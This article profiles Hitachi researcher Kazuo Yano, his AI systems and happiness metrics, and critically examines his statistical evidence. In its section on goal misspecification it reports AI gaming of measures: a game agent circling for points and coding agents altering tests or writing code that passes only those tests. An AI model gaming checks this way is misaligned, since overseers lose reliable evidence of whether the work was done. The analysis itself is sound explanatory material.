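# Kazuo Yano on artificial intelligence, human happiness and risk

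## Who Kazuo Yano is and what he means by AI

Kazuo Yano is a Japanese physicist and engineer who has spent his working life at Hitachi, the Japanese electronics and infrastructure group. He is a Hitachi Fellow, a title the company gives to very few researchers, and he runs Happiness Planet, a company Hitachi set up in 2020 to turn his research on happiness at work into products. Since the mid-2010s he has argued, mostly in Japanese, that people should give artificial intelligence human happiness as its goal, and that AI should amplify what workers can do instead of competing with them. He came to this view through his work on microchips, wearable sensors and business data.

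### From microchips to happiness

Yano studied theoretical physics at Waseda University in Tokyo and joined Hitachi in 1984 with a master's degree. His family ran a traditional inn, and he wanted to try life as a company employee just once, according to Kawabata (2023) in *The People of Hitachi*, a profile on Hitachi's website. He worked on semiconductors for almost twenty years. His best-known result there, from 1993, was the world's first single-electron memory that worked at room temperature. Such a device stores information by holding or releasing one electron, and earlier versions needed extreme cold because heat normally jostles electrons too much. His official Hitachi profile, *Kazuo YANO, D.Eng*, also credits him with early work on complementary pass-transistor logic, a design for logic circuits, and lists three awards from the 1990s from the IEEE, the international engineers' association.

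In 2003 Hitachi decided to leave the semiconductor business. Yano then headed a department in a research institute that had worked on more than 200 semiconductor projects, and everyone on them needed a new subject. In 2016 he told Japan SPOTLIGHT, an English-language magazine of the Japan Economic Foundation, that he and his colleagues chose data because they expected it to shape the future of computing more than hardware would. Yano himself added happiness to the research. Kubota (2022) interviewed him for an advertising-research foundation in *人間とテクノロジーとの幸せな関係* ("The happy relationship between people and technology"). Yano recalled wondering since his student days what people value most in the end, and concluding that it was happiness. He said nobody else was combining that question with data analysis, so he thought there might be an undiscovered continent in it.

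By 2006 his group had a wearable sensor that recorded how people moved and whom they met face to face. For the next fourteen years they collected these records in many workplaces and compared them with business results and with questionnaires on how happy employees felt. Looking for partners in psychology, Yano flew to California more or less unannounced to see Sonja Lyubomirsky, who is known for her research on happiness and productivity. In 2012 the two published an article with Joseph Chancellor in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on whether technology can make people happy.

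Yano's work with data went badly at first. In a 2016 Hitachi interview, *By Using AI, Data Itself Will Be Intelligent*, he admitted that years of statistics and machine learning had cost more than they brought in. Around 2009 he concluded that no amount of data contains "intent", and that a human has to supply it. Much of his later thinking about AI builds on that idea. In 2015 his group announced Hitachi AI Technology/H, or H for short, a program that takes a business goal and a body of data from its user. Hitachi made him a Fellow in 2018.

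### Happiness Planet and its products

Yano founded Happiness Planet in July 2020. He explained to Kubota that a large company will always care more about developing a business with annual sales of a trillion yen than about taking a new one from nothing to a hundred million. He asked his core colleagues to resign from Hitachi instead of joining on secondment because, in his experience, people who can go back at any time do not take a new business seriously. Happiness Planet had about a dozen employees in 2022. Yano himself was still both a Hitachi Fellow and chief executive of Happiness Planet when the two companies launched their newest product in August 2025.

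The older product is a smartphone app. In trials described in Hitachi's slides (2021), 4,300 people in 83 organisations used it. The paid service, Happiness Planet Gym, opened in May 2022. Every morning the app shows each member one of sixteen themes, such as trust or passion. The member writes about twenty characters on how they mean to approach the day, and two or three colleagues send back encouragement. The software reshuffles these small groups every week. The app is meant to get people talking who have no business reason to talk, and so to create what Yano calls triangles, in which two people whom someone often talks to also talk to each other. Members never report afterwards on what they achieved, because Yano thinks such reports soon become material for appraisals and people then start to watch what they write. About 120 companies had joined when Kubota spoke to Yano in 2022, and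 Kawabata put the number at roughly 130 the following March.

The newer product, Happiness Planet FIRA, runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and is sold to senior managers. According to Hitachi's *Self-developing AI service “Happiness Planet FIRA” goes live* (2025), Yano designed 600 AI "agents" for it, each with its own speciality and way of arguing. They include a "Super CFO", a "Dr. Innovator" and imitations of five real people, one of whom is Yano. A manager types in a problem, the software picks suitable agents, and another program controls which of them contribute, in what order, at what length and in what mood. Hitachi calls the result an "intelligence amplifier", a phrase it traces to the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart.

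Hitachi also published a test in which FIRA and thirteen widely used AI models answered ten management questions. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, graded the answers from 1 to 8 on seven criteria, including surprise, depth and metacognition, without knowing which system had produced them. FIRA scored 27 points above the average of the others, on a scale where ten points are one standard deviation. That is a large gap, but Hitachi designed the test. The marking scheme gives high marks to answers that stretch the user's thinking, which Hitachi built FIRA to produce, and low marks to answers that a manager could easily have thought of. The company calls this an objective evaluation, but it is better evidence that FIRA's answers are unusual than that they are good. No human graded the answers, and nobody checked whether managers made better decisions afterwards.

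### The books

Most Japanese readers know Yano through two books, both from the Tokyo publisher Soshisha. *The Invisible Hand of Data* (2014) is based on the sensor records. In it, Yano argues that human behaviour, measured minute by minute, follows statistical regularities much as physical matter does. He also argues that a computer searching such records can find causes of profit or happiness that no manager would have thought to look for. The book made at least one list of the year's ten best business books and was translated into Chinese, Korean and English. English texts also call it *Invisible Hand of Data* or *Data's Invisible Hands*.

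*The Age of Unpredictability* (2021) is more about how to live and how to run a company. Its starting point is that nobody can forecast the future well enough to manage by fixed plans and standard procedures, so organisations have to keep experimenting and learning. The book argues that happy groups, in which people support one another, do this better. It treats happiness as something people can practise, which comes before good work rather than as a reward for it.

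A third book, *Trinity Organization*, came out in 2025. In it, Yano argues that companies must give up the traditional hierarchy in the age of generative AI, according to Hitachi's summary in a sponsored interview.

### Machine learning, outcomes and objective functions

Yano explains AI through the history of work. In the early twentieth century the American engineer Frederick Taylor raised factory productivity by breaking jobs into standard steps that anyone could learn quickly. On Yano's account, people used computers to apply the same idea to office work, picking out the steps that never change and writing programs to carry them out. That works for routine tasks, but he puts 70–80% of jobs in advanced economies in knowledge work and services, where tomorrow's task differs from today's, and he thinks the method has reached its limit there. He wants AI to be a computer that turns data about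 a changing world into new programs by itself.

This is close to the ordinary definition of machine learning, in which a person supplies examples or a way of keeping score, and the computer adjusts the numbers in a general formula until its results fit the examples or its score goes up. Conventional programming requires a person to write down the rules, but in machine learning no one has to know them in advance, and sometimes no one can work them out afterwards.

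The keeping of score needs an objective function: a formula that assigns a number to each possible action so that the machine can choose among them. Suppose a shop wants to know where its staff should stand. Let *x* be one possible arrangement and *f*(*x*) the sales that the program predicts for it from past data. The program works out *f*(*x*) for many arrangements and recommends the one with the highest value. If the shop also cares about overtime, the formula might become

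*f*(*x*) = predicted sales − *w* × predicted overtime,

where *w* says how much an hour of overtime counts against a yen of sales. The data can tell the machine how sales and overtime respond to *x*. They cannot tell it what *w* ought to be. This is one way to make sense of Yano's remark that data has no intent.

Past data is not always necessary. In 2015 Yano's team demonstrated a robot that learned to ride a swing by trial and error. They gave it an objective function, which was to swing as well as it could, but no examples of how to do it.

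Yano talks less about objective functions than about *outcomes*, and he uses the English word. An outcome is the measured result that the user wants. He told Japan SPOTLIGHT that outcomes include a client's sales, costs, number of customers and customer satisfaction, with profit as the main outcome for a business and happiness as the ultimate one for human beings. The objective function is the formula that represents this real-world result inside the machine. The two are nearly the same for sales, which a till records directly, but measuring happiness requires someone to decide first what to count.

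### General-purpose AI is not AGI

In 2016 Hitachi advertised H as the only "multi-purpose AI" in the world. Yano meant something much more modest than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, though that is what the phrase suggests to a reader in 2026. The confusion comes from the Japanese adjective *han'yō*, "for general use", which is part of the standard term for AGI (*han'yō jinkō chinō*) and also describes any tool that serves several purposes.

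Yano described AI as "generalized software", on the analogy that a computer is generalised hardware, a single machine with many uses. Companies used to commission a separate AI system for each operation, which was slow and expensive. H was one program that an engineer could connect to a company's accounting and planning software, supply-chain system or customer records without rewriting it. Yano's official profile counts more than 60 applications in 14 fields. In all of them, somebody supplies a table of data and names the number to raise or lower, and the program searches for what affects it. H was general in the way a spreadsheet is. It could not hold a conversation or take up a task that nobody had first put into that form, and Yano did not claim that it could. He said companies would need people able to translate their messy real problems into a scheme that the AI could work on.

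So when Yano wrote about general-purpose AI in the 2010s, he was not forecasting human-level machines, and quoting him as if he were would misrepresent him.

Yano's definition of AI as a machine that works towards a measured outcome fits H well but fits his current product, FIRA, rather badly. Language models are general in a stronger sense than H, because one trained model can discuss finance, history and personnel without anyone attaching it to anything. H also depended on business data and a precise outcome, and FIRA drops both. In 2016 Yano named Hitachi's wide range of business data as its great advantage over Google and Amazon, but Hitachi now promotes FIRA as needing no data from the customer. In a 2025 Hitachi interview, *最良のコンサルタントは生成AIの中にいる* ("The best consultant is inside generative AI"), Yano said a manager using FIRA may leave the question vague, because anyone who can state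 a problem sharply already more or less knows the answer. The idea of amplifying people has survived from the earlier period.

### What kind of record this is

Yano has published scientific papers, including some peer-reviewed work on happiness, such as a study of triangles at work in *Scientific Reports* in 2022. (Kawabata and Kubota both print the journal's name as "Nature/Scientific Reports", but it is a separate and much less selective journal from the publisher of *Nature*.) His views on what AI is for, however, are mostly in essays, interviews and dialogues, a large share of them published by Hitachi. He also sells what he describes. The 2025 interview with a title about the best consultant concerns a product that he wants managers to treat as their consultant. In October 2025, at the technology fair CEATEC, he declared that the era of generative AI was over, and Hitachi's *CEATEC2025*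 report presents FIRA as what comes next. This doesn't make him wrong, but the figures on clients, sales and benchmark scores usually come from someone who benefits if they look good.

The bigger weakness is probably that his interviewers are friendly and rarely follow up. Japan SPOTLIGHT introduced him as a man correcting misperceptions about AI. When he credited his system with a rise in orders at a call centre, nobody asked what had happened at comparable call centres without it. When he denied that AI would widen income gaps, the next question was about education. The dialogues are much the same. In *生命に学び，人に寄り添うAI* ("AI that learns from life and stays close to people"), a 2016 dialogue in Hitachi's own technical journal, Hitachi Hyoron, the strategist Kazuto Ataka did ask whether AI combined with robotics might produce something truly hostile to humans. Yano answered briefly on ethics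 and regulation, Ataka agreed that society must keep such technologies under control, and neither pressed the point.

Kubota and Kawabata also repeat figures without defining the units. Kubota writes that Yano drew on more than 10 million items of data, while Kawabata, a few months later, gives the figure as 5 billion data points. Both may be correct if one counts days of wear and the other counts single sensor readings.

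Yano has offered his own standard for judging such claims. He told Kubota that science can never finally verify its results, which remain hypotheses, and that a scientist's job is to face the possibility that data will refute them. He cited the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a claim is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. This is a fair test for a happiness index, but his interviewers have mostly not applied it.

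Translation also makes it harder to tell what Yano means. Several of the texts that an outsider is likely to find first are in English that he may not have chosen word for word; a rewriting company helped to prepare the Japan SPOTLIGHT interview, for example. In that interview he says he believes that "AI has understood what constitutes human happiness". The sentences just before this describe a program that relates sensor readings to a happiness score and searches for ways to raise the score, so it is safer to read the statement as a description of that program than to take it literally.

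## Who sets the goal: outcomes, levels of AI and the singularity

Yano gave his fullest account of what people should decide and what they can leave to a machine in *AIで予測不能な時代に挑む* ("Taking on an unpredictable age with AI"), an essay in the April 2016 issue of Hitachi Hyoron. He starts with jobs that can't be fully set out in a manual. A department store assistant, for example, serves customers but also fills in forms, checks stock and monitors deliveries, and nobody can write down in advance how she should divide her time. Yano thinks she can judge this well only if she knows the purpose of the work. That purpose is the outcome, and he wants software to start from it too.

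### The five elements

Yano breaks the handling of an unforeseen situation into five decisions:

1. Outcome: what are we aiming for?
2. Scope: how much should we take into account? In practice this means which data go into the machine.
3. Options: which actions could we carry out?
4. Criterion: by what standard do we choose among them? This is the objective function, which Yano calls an evaluation function.
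5. Choice: which action do we take?

Yano's list of things to revise after seeing the results of an action includes the scope, the options, the criterion and the choice, but not the outcome. He defines the outcome as the measure used to tell good results from bad, equates it with a company's key performance indicator, and writes that choosing it is an important human judgement that should, in principle, stay with people.

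According to Yano, it is easy to write a program with these five parts for one known problem, but hard to make it work on problems that nobody described beforehand. The usual method is to sort situations into classes and prepare a response to each, but real businesses need an enormous number of classes, and someone has to keep updating them.

Oddly, his favourite historical example is a method of this kind. The *I Ching*, the ancient Chinese Book of Changes, sorts changing situations into 64 patterns and gives advice on each. Yano writes the patterns as six-digit binary numbers. Educated Japanese of the nineteenth century knew them well, and the name of the *Kanrin Maru*, the ship that took the statesman Katsu Kaishū to America, combines two of them. Yano says that AI also chooses an action from a prepared set according to the situation. But two patterns in a row give only 4,096 cases, and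 the problem he describes next is much bigger.

### The warehouse

Yano's worked example is a distribution warehouse where Hitachi connected H to the existing management software, which tracks stock and orders. The outcome sought was the shortest total working time. The scope was the data in that software, and the options were the sequences in which staff could pick the day's orders. Staff could pick a thousand orders in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 sequences, a number with 2,568 digits, so no computer can try them all.

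Every night the warehouse software sends its recent data to H, which looks for conditions under which total working time tends to be shorter and builds its criterion from them. The next morning, when several thousand shipping orders have come in, H puts them in sequence and prints the picking lists. The staff work from these lists but also try out their own methods, which sometimes save time and sometimes waste it. The results go into the following night's data and are used in the next schedule. Yano reports that productivity rose by 8%, though he gives no figures for a similar warehouse without H.

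Hitachi's *Enterprises of the Future Will Need Multi-purpose AIs*, an interview with Yano, uses golf to explain how H finds its conditions. A golfer's score is one number per hole, 18 in a round, while a motion sensor produces tens of thousands of readings per hole, so it makes no sense to correlate the two directly. A person gets round this by guessing, for example, that more practice swings lead to better scores, and then counting practice swings. But a machine that only tests such guesses cannot get beyond what people have already thought of. H therefore generates millions of hypotheses by itself, checks them against past data and combines the ones that pass. With so many hypotheses and so few outcomes, some will fit the past by luck, so the daily trial on the warehouse floor is a better test of them than the old records.

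The pickers can change H's criterion by improvising, but they have no say over the outcome. In Japan SPOTLIGHT, Yano looked forward to a time when every worker would choose their own goal and AI would supply a way to reach it, but in the warehouse the company chose the goal. Hitachi may also influence the choice. In the Hitachi Hyoron essay, Yano advises sales staff to ask clients what outcome they expect and how they would measure success, then to steer them away from outcomes that will not repay the cost and towards ones that will. This is sensible consulting, but Yano is firm that a human should choose the outcome and says much less about which human. His rule can be met when a client chooses with guidance from a supplier that has something to sell, even if nobody asks the workers.

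### Fixed procedures and fixed goals

Yano often attacks plans and rules, but in the 2016 essay he criticises fixed procedures rather than fixed goals. He complains that companies standardise work that keeps changing, and that people stick with a method that once worked even after the situation has changed.

Yano took the same position in later statements. In *AI is a mechanism for creating diversity*, Yano (2017) objected to the twentieth-century habit of making everyone follow a single rule. He proposed "outcome thinking", in which different people and places may work in different ways as long as the numerical results are good. In 2021 Hitachi slides, he contrasted two ways of running an organisation, rejecting one based on cycles of planning and checking, standardised work, internal controls against human error, and cheap, obedient staff. He recommended repeated experiment and learning,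 units that can act by themselves, and investment in people who are positive and independent. He also recommended holding to the purpose and not to the means, which is close to the opposite of calling for goals to be revised.

Discussing his 2021 book in a Hitachi interview, Yano said that we constantly face problems we cannot solve merely by applying what we already know. Here too he is talking about methods. None of these statements includes a recommendation that companies regularly reconsider whether they are pursuing the right outcome.

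Yano knows that people can choose goals badly. When Ataka remarked in their Hitachi Hyoron dialogue that asking the right question matters more than data-processing technique, Yano replied that his group's failures mostly came from picking the wrong issue. He added that Japanese people should get better at creating good problems by distilling them from concrete experience. This advice covers the start of a project, but he does not explain how a team would notice halfway through that it had set the wrong outcome, or who would have the authority to change it.

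In Yano's earlier account, only a human could supply the "intent". FIRA loosens this requirement by accepting a vague question. A manager can rethink the goal during the exchange, but the software also gains some influence over the intent.

### Levels 0 to 4

Yano uses the five elements to rank AI systems by how many of the decisions they make from data. He defines four levels of AI, plus a level 0 for ordinary software.

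| Level | What the system works out from data | What people still supply | Yano's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the rules | Most business software in 2016 |
| 1 | The values of parameters that people have specified | Outcome, scope, options and the form of the criterion | Product recommendations, question answering |
| 2 | The criterion and the choice | Outcome, scope and options | Warehouses, factories, sales |
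| 3 | The options as well | Outcome and scope | Discovering drugs and materials, generating programs |
| 4 | The scope as well | The outcome | Company strategy, city design, measures to raise happiness |

Yano placed H at level 2 and believed it was the first system of that kind in practical use. His examples at levels 3 and 4 were forecasts without dates. Level 3 is harder because a new drug or program requires a procedure, with steps that repeat or depend on what happened earlier, so the number of possibilities grows enormously. At level 4 the system would also decide which data to look at. Yano thought it could then devise growth strategies for countries and the actions needed to make people happy. In his table, the outcome is still given at level 4.

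Yano wrote that there was no doubt machines would reach levels 3 and 4. He describes intelligence as a search by trial and error, an idea he takes from the computing pioneer Alan Turing, and he argued that evolution had already proved such a search can succeed. Existing programs look for good solutions either at random or close to the best ones found so far, which he compares to prospecting for gold in outer space. He thinks physics offers a shortcut. Because resources are limited while the variety of their combinations keeps growing, good solutions should be crowded together in a small part of the search space.

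He says one can prove this, and cites his own first book. But knowing a general law about energy and entropy is far from knowing where to find useful drugs. Evolution may show that blind processes can produce very capable things, but nobody set an outcome for it, so it is no evidence for his view that people can keep control of the outcome while a machine does everything else.

### The forecasts ten years later

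Both of Yano's level 3 examples now have real counterparts. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and has tested it in patients. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude write and rewrite working programs. Yano had imagined software generated from examples alone, and these models usually start from a written request or existing code, but he was right about the kind of work AI would take on.

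Yano was less right about where higher-level AI would come from. In 2016 he put deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, at level 1. He described it as essentially a more complicated form of regression, the fitting of a line to data, and thought it necessarily led to specialised systems, with question answering as one example. Claude and other large language models are products of deep learning, yet they answer questions, write programs and do much else. A coding agent also decides which files to read before it changes anything, which is a choice of scope and belongs to level 4 on Yano's scale. He expected AI to advance one level at a time from systems like H, but language models came from a level below H and reached several of the higher levels together.

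### AGI and the singularity

Yano called the pursuit of generality the right direction for AI, but he objected to the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. Much of the talk about the singularity depended on that question. He wrote that the term had no clear definition and that generality grows in stages. This is good advice for practical purposes, because knowing that a system chooses its own options but not its own data is more useful than knowing whether somebody would call it AGI.

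He also rejected the idea of machines overtaking people. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion at the board game Go, newspapers reported a defeat for humanity. Yano saw a contest between two groups of humans, one relying on personal experience and the other using computers to learn systematically from recorded games. He pointed out that nobody on the development team played at a professional level. He concluded that when a machine does better than any individual, human ability has grown.

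None of this answers people who worry about a singularity. A gradual change can still reach a point where nobody can check or correct what the machines are doing, and on Yano's own scale people have handed over everything except the choice of outcome by level 4. Having humans choose the outcome doesn't answer the worry either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Yano lists among his references, is largely about machines that pursue a goal people gave them. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine told to make us smile does so by paralysing our facial muscles.

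Yano does not seem to have discussed the singularity publicly again since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. His recent remarks, in the 2025 Hitachi interview about FIRA and in the CEATEC talk that Hitachi reported, are about amplifying people. The first search result is sometimes a Hitachi dialogue titled "The singularity has already come", but its speakers are the Kyoto philosopher Yasuo Deguchi and two Hitachi researchers, Chiaki Hirai and Aya Ohori, so it is not evidence of Yano's opinion.

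### When the measure misses the intent

Yano told Japan SPOTLIGHT that users of AI need only enter what they want to achieve, not how to achieve it. But what they enter is a measure, and a system can score well on it without doing what they wanted. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines are rewarded for raising it.

Let *M*(*x*) be the measured result of an action *x*, and *V*(*x*) its value to the people concerned. The machine picks the available action with the highest *M*. If it gets more actions to choose from, the highest available *M* can only rise or stay the same, but the *V* of the action it picks may rise or fall, possibly by a lot.

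In the warehouse this hardly matters, because H could only rearrange the orders that people gave it. If one sequence saved three hours of work but made the last lorry leave late, H would choose it, because total working time does not include the lorry's delay, but a supervisor would notice the same evening. A system at level 3 can invent its own options. It might sensibly group similar orders together, but it might also drop the final check of each parcel, since both reduce working time. At level 4 it could also leave customers' complaints out of the data it uses. H was fairly safe at level 2 largely because people had also fixed its scope and options. Each higher level on Yano's scale removes one of these protections, until safety depends entirely on how well somebody described the outcome.

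Yano's own swing robot is a harmless example of what this freedom does. Its only goal was to swing wider, and it discovered that it could do this by bending its knees twice in every swing. This caused no problem because a wide swing was all the team wanted.

Other systems show that naming the outcome is not enough. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for its score, expecting that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and it scored well without finishing the course. Coding agents built on language models, when told to make a program pass its tests, sometimes alter the tests or write code that works only for those tests.

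Yano could reply that people can judge the results and reset the outcome as well as the other four elements, though he would have to extend his scheme to say so. If parcels start to arrive with the wrong contents, the manager adds errors to the measure and H starts again that night. This should work wherever results come in quickly, someone who doesn't rely on the same measure sees them, and a bad day does little harm. The warehouse meets these conditions, as do most of the businesses where Hitachi used H.

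Drug development meets fewer of them, since the results take years and a mistake can injure patients. Regulators therefore require separate trials, with their own measures, before a company may sell a drug, rather than simply waiting and adjusting. Another difficulty arises in large software projects, where AI can produce code much faster than anyone can read it. People have to judge the code largely by automatic tests, on which coding agents sometimes cheat.

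The reply is weakest where a single failure would do lasting damage. Yano told Japan SPOTLIGHT that AI handles rare events such as earthquakes very badly, because there are no data until they happen. People who correct a goal by watching its results have the same problem, because they learn that the goal was wrong only after the harm has occurred.

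## How happiness is measured and used as a goal

Yano calls happiness the ultimate outcome because, as he told Japan SPOTLIGHT, profits should lead to it. An AI system that serves only profit is therefore directed at a means to happiness instead of the happiness people want.

Yano also gives managers an argument that treats happiness as a means to higher sales, whereas his other argument treats it as the end. The two could both be true. In *Measuring Happiness Using Wearable Technology* (2015), Yano, Akitomi and colleagues cite research in which happy people were 37% more productive at work and 300% more creative than unhappy people. They add that success and health contribute only 10% to happiness, so happiness comes first and results follow.

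The same paper ends by discussing Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who made "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" the standard of right and wrong. Yano and his co-authors think the criticism of Bentham was essentially that nobody can measure happiness, and that their sensor could change this. But philosophers have also objected that a large total can hide a few people's misery, and that people want things other than pleasant states, and a better sensor answers neither objection. The measurement still deserves a close look, because a machine can only pursue happiness as a number.

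### From body movement to a number

Employees wear a chest badge containing an accelerometer, which records movement in three directions 50 times a second. Software then marks each short stretch of time as moving or still, counting even nodding or typing as moving. Yano compares the result to a barcode. The software pools the lengths of all the moving spells in a group and analyzes their distribution.

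The lengths are very uneven. Typically 30% of the spells account for 70% of the moving time. Yano's group describes this with a "1/T rule": the longer someone has been moving, the less likely they are to stop in the next moment. If *T* is the time since the spell began, then

chance of stopping in the next moment = *a* / *T*,

where *a* is a constant. It follows that the share of spells longer than *T* shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*ᵃ. The 30–70 split implies an *a* of about 1.4. In that case 38% of the spells that reach ten minutes go on to reach twenty, and 38% of those go on to reach forty. If the chance of stopping stayed constant instead, and 38% again got from ten minutes to twenty, only 14% of the survivors would reach forty.

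The happiness index scores how closely a group follows the rule. A group with a wide mix of short and long spells of movement scores high, and its graph has a long tail. In a low-scoring group, the graph drops sharply. Yano writes in the 2016 essay that people in such a group tend to move for about ten minutes and then stop, all alike, like slices from one stick of patterned candy. The index does not measure how much people move, so sales staff, who walk around more than clerks, do not always score higher.

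The 2015 paper and the 2016 essay describe what kind of pattern counts as happy, but neither gives the formula that turns this distribution into a score, so readers could not calculate the index from their own sensor data. By October 2017, Hitachi had adapted the method to the accelerometer in an ordinary smartphone, so the badge was no longer necessary (Hitachi, 2017).

### Ten organisations and ten points

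To check the index, Yano's group collected about 5,000 person-days of data from 468 employees in ten organisations across seven companies. The employees also answered 20 questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 3. The 2016 essay presents these as questions about happiness, but the 2015 paper identifies them as the CES-D, a standard depression questionnaire, with the scoring reversed so that 60 points means happiest. Sixteen of the 20 questions describe bad experiences, so somebody who is merely all right can come close to a perfect score. Yano and his co-authors reply, correctly, that any measure of happiness must at least register the fall that comes with depression, but this is only a minimum requirement.

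The correlation between the index and the questionnaire was 0.94 according to the essay and 0.92 according to the paper. Neither text explains the difference. The Japanese original of the paper makes it clear that the group compared averages for each organisation, so the correlation rests on ten points and not on 468. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert *r* to a quantity that behaves more regularly:

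*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)], with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3).

For *r* = 0.94 and *n* = 10, *z* is 1.74 with a standard error of 0.38. The 95% interval for *z* runs from 1.00 to 2.48, which corresponds to a correlation between about 0.76 and 0.99, still a strong relationship. The 2015 paper puts the likelihood of a chance result below one in a million, but ten points with a correlation of 0.92 give a likelihood of roughly one in 6,000. The essay claims only significance at the 1% level.

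A bigger worry is that the group may have found the index by chance. Yano writes that they analysed their records, partly with AI, until they discovered a pattern that correlated with happiness, but he does not say how many patterns they tried. Anyone who tests a thousand unrelated patterns on ten data points will usually find one with a correlation of nearly 0.9 by luck.

The group had biological reasons to look at rhythms of movement. Yano told Ataka in Hitachi Hyoron that humans, mice and even flies share similar rhythms, which break down in a similar way in depressed people and in animals genetically altered to resemble them. The natural next step would be to fix the formula and test it in ten new organisations.

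Even a perfect correlation between averages would not show how happy any one employee is. Hitachi acknowledges in a footnote to *Workstyle advice from AI helping to raise workplace happiness* (2017) that the technology measures the average happiness of a person and nearby colleagues, not that person's own happiness. A team can therefore score well while one member is miserable.

WBCSD's *Hitachi AI for Happiness* (2018), a case study from a business association for sustainable development, makes the less careful claim that the sensors are reliable enough to make questionnaires obsolete. But the evidence linking the index to happiness comes from questionnaires, so if those are unreliable, the index is too.

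### The call centre

Yano's best-known business results come from a call centre that sold a service by ringing potential customers. He reports two figures for it, 34% and 27%, which are easy to confuse but mean different things.

For 29 days, 215 employees at two sites wore badges. The order rate was 34% higher on days when the index was above average than on days when it was below. The group pooled the two sites, which gave 58 site-days, so part of the gap may reflect one site being both livelier and better at selling. Sales could also affect the index, since a morning of good sales probably cheers people up.

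Yano checked whether the good days were just the days when the best sellers were at work, and found that they were not. Orders rose on days when staff chatted more during breaks, and the people who seemed to lift everyone else did not sell more themselves. He compares them to two reserve players whom the manager of the baseball champions SoftBank Hawks praised for keeping the bench noisy. From this he draws a general law that happiness and performance belong to groups and not to individuals. Managers who look only at personal sales figures would miss this effect. But the finding does not rule out that staff had a better list of phone numbers or a more attractive offer on some days.

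Hitachi gave call-centre supervisors software that listed whom to speak to first each day, and after a year or more of use the order rate had reportedly risen by 27%. (The 2015 paper gives the gain as more than 20%.) Yano mentions no control group in the paper, the essay or the Japan SPOTLIGHT interview, so changes in staff, prices or products over that time could have caused the rise. Supervisors may also raise orders by deliberately talking to people, whomever they choose. Hitachi could have tested this easily by giving supervisors a random list of names on half the days.

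In 2016 Hitachi tested daily advice on working style with about 600 people in 26 of its own sales departments. Departments whose index rose during the trial finished the next quarter 11% above their order target on average, and those whose index fell finished 16% below. This gap of 27 percentage points is separate from the other 27% figure. It doesn't show that a rising index improved sales, because departments weren't assigned to rise or fall, and a team that can see good orders coming may well be in a better mood.

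The 2016 essay adds two smaller results. Shops sold 15% more on days with a high index, and in four development projects the index two months after the start correlated with later sales. Yano calls the second result statistically significant, but it is based on four data points.

One experiment in the essay does have a proper control group. Yano, Lyubomirsky and Chancellor (2012) randomly divided employees into two halves. Once a week for five weeks, one half wrote down three good things that had happened and the other half wrote down any three things. Two months later, those who had written about good things were happier, felt more attached to their organisation and moved more in the mornings. This is good evidence that a few minutes of writing can help. The experiment does not test whether AI can raise happiness, because no AI chose what anybody did.

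### Triangles and depression

*Universal association between depressive symptoms and social-network structures in the workplace* (Lee, Sato and colleagues, 2022) reports the research behind the Happiness Planet app. Yano is a co-author, and the senior author is Yoshihiro Miyake of the Tokyo Institute of Technology. The 449 participants, from ten Japanese organisations, wore badges that exchanged infrared signals when two wearers faced each other within two metres.

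For each person they calculated a clustering coefficient, the share of possible triangles that really exist:

*C* = number of triangles / [*k*(*k* − 1)/2],

where *k* is the number of people someone talks to. An employee who talks to four colleagues has six pairs around them. If three of those pairs also talk to each other, *C* is 0.5.

People with more triangles had slightly fewer depressive symptoms. The correlation was −0.16, or −0.18 when the researchers gave more weight to frequent contacts, which accounts for about 3% of the differences between people. When Lee and colleagues averaged over clusters of about thirteen people who mostly talked among themselves, the correlation strengthened to −0.65, and across whole organisations it was −0.71. Averaging can make a correlation much stronger, which is a reason not to read the 0.94 as describing individuals.

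Yano makes a stronger causal claim than Lee and colleagues do. He told Kubota that a V makes a group unhappy and that in a triangle everyone becomes happy. Lee and colleagues write that isolation may lead to depression, depression may lead to isolation, or something else may lead to both. They also write that ten Japanese companies are a limited basis for the word "universal" in their title.

The data are also older than the publication date suggests. Hitachi collected them in 2009 from 470 employees in ten organisations, who filled in the same depression questionnaire. The 468-person study probably used the same records. If so, the results on the index and the triangles come from one dataset and do not independently confirm each other.

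In *Physical Engagement in Face-to-Face Interaction Is Associated with Depressive Symptoms*, Lee, Sato and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these records. How much people moved in conversation had no clear relation to their own depression scores, but it was negatively associated with the scores of the people they talked to (−0.25). This fits Yano's idea that happiness is a property of groups, but it also means that a badge's readings are a poor guide to how its wearer feels.

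Evidence from outside Hitachi gives partial support. For *Depressive symptoms are associated with social isolation in face-to-face interaction networks*, Elmer and Stadtfeld (2020) gave electronic name tags to 123 students on weekends in a remote camp house. The more depressed students spent less time with others, and more of that time in pairs than in groups, which resembles a shortage of triangles. But the researchers measured the symptoms before the weekend, so they came before the pattern of contact. If the same is true in offices, adding triangles may do less for depression than Yano hopes.

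### How the app makes triangles

Yano points out that an ordinary organisation chart consists entirely of Vs, with lines from a manager to each subordinate and none between subordinates. He thinks that Japanese companies used to create the missing connections through sports days and cherry-blossom parties, and that efficiency drives and remote work have removed many of them. He wants the app's weekly groups to provide these connections instead. Hitachi (2022) described a learning algorithm that uses accumulated data to form the groups, each of three people, looking for combinations likely to leave their members in a better state. Members earn points for following the app's suggestions, and the best teams win awards in a contest between companies.

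The main published result comes from four public trials, each lasting about three weeks. Hitachi (2021) reported that participants' "psychological capital", roughly their confidence and positive outlook, rose by about 33%, and equated this with a 10% rise in operating profit. The figure compares participants before and after they took part in something new and competed with other teams. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

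The app also differs from the research behind it. Lee and colleagues found that the link with depression came mainly from lively face-to-face conversations, with plenty of body movement, between people who happened to talk at work. In the app, people matched by an algorithm exchange short written messages. These may help too, but the 2022 study is not evidence that they do.

### Has AI understood happiness?

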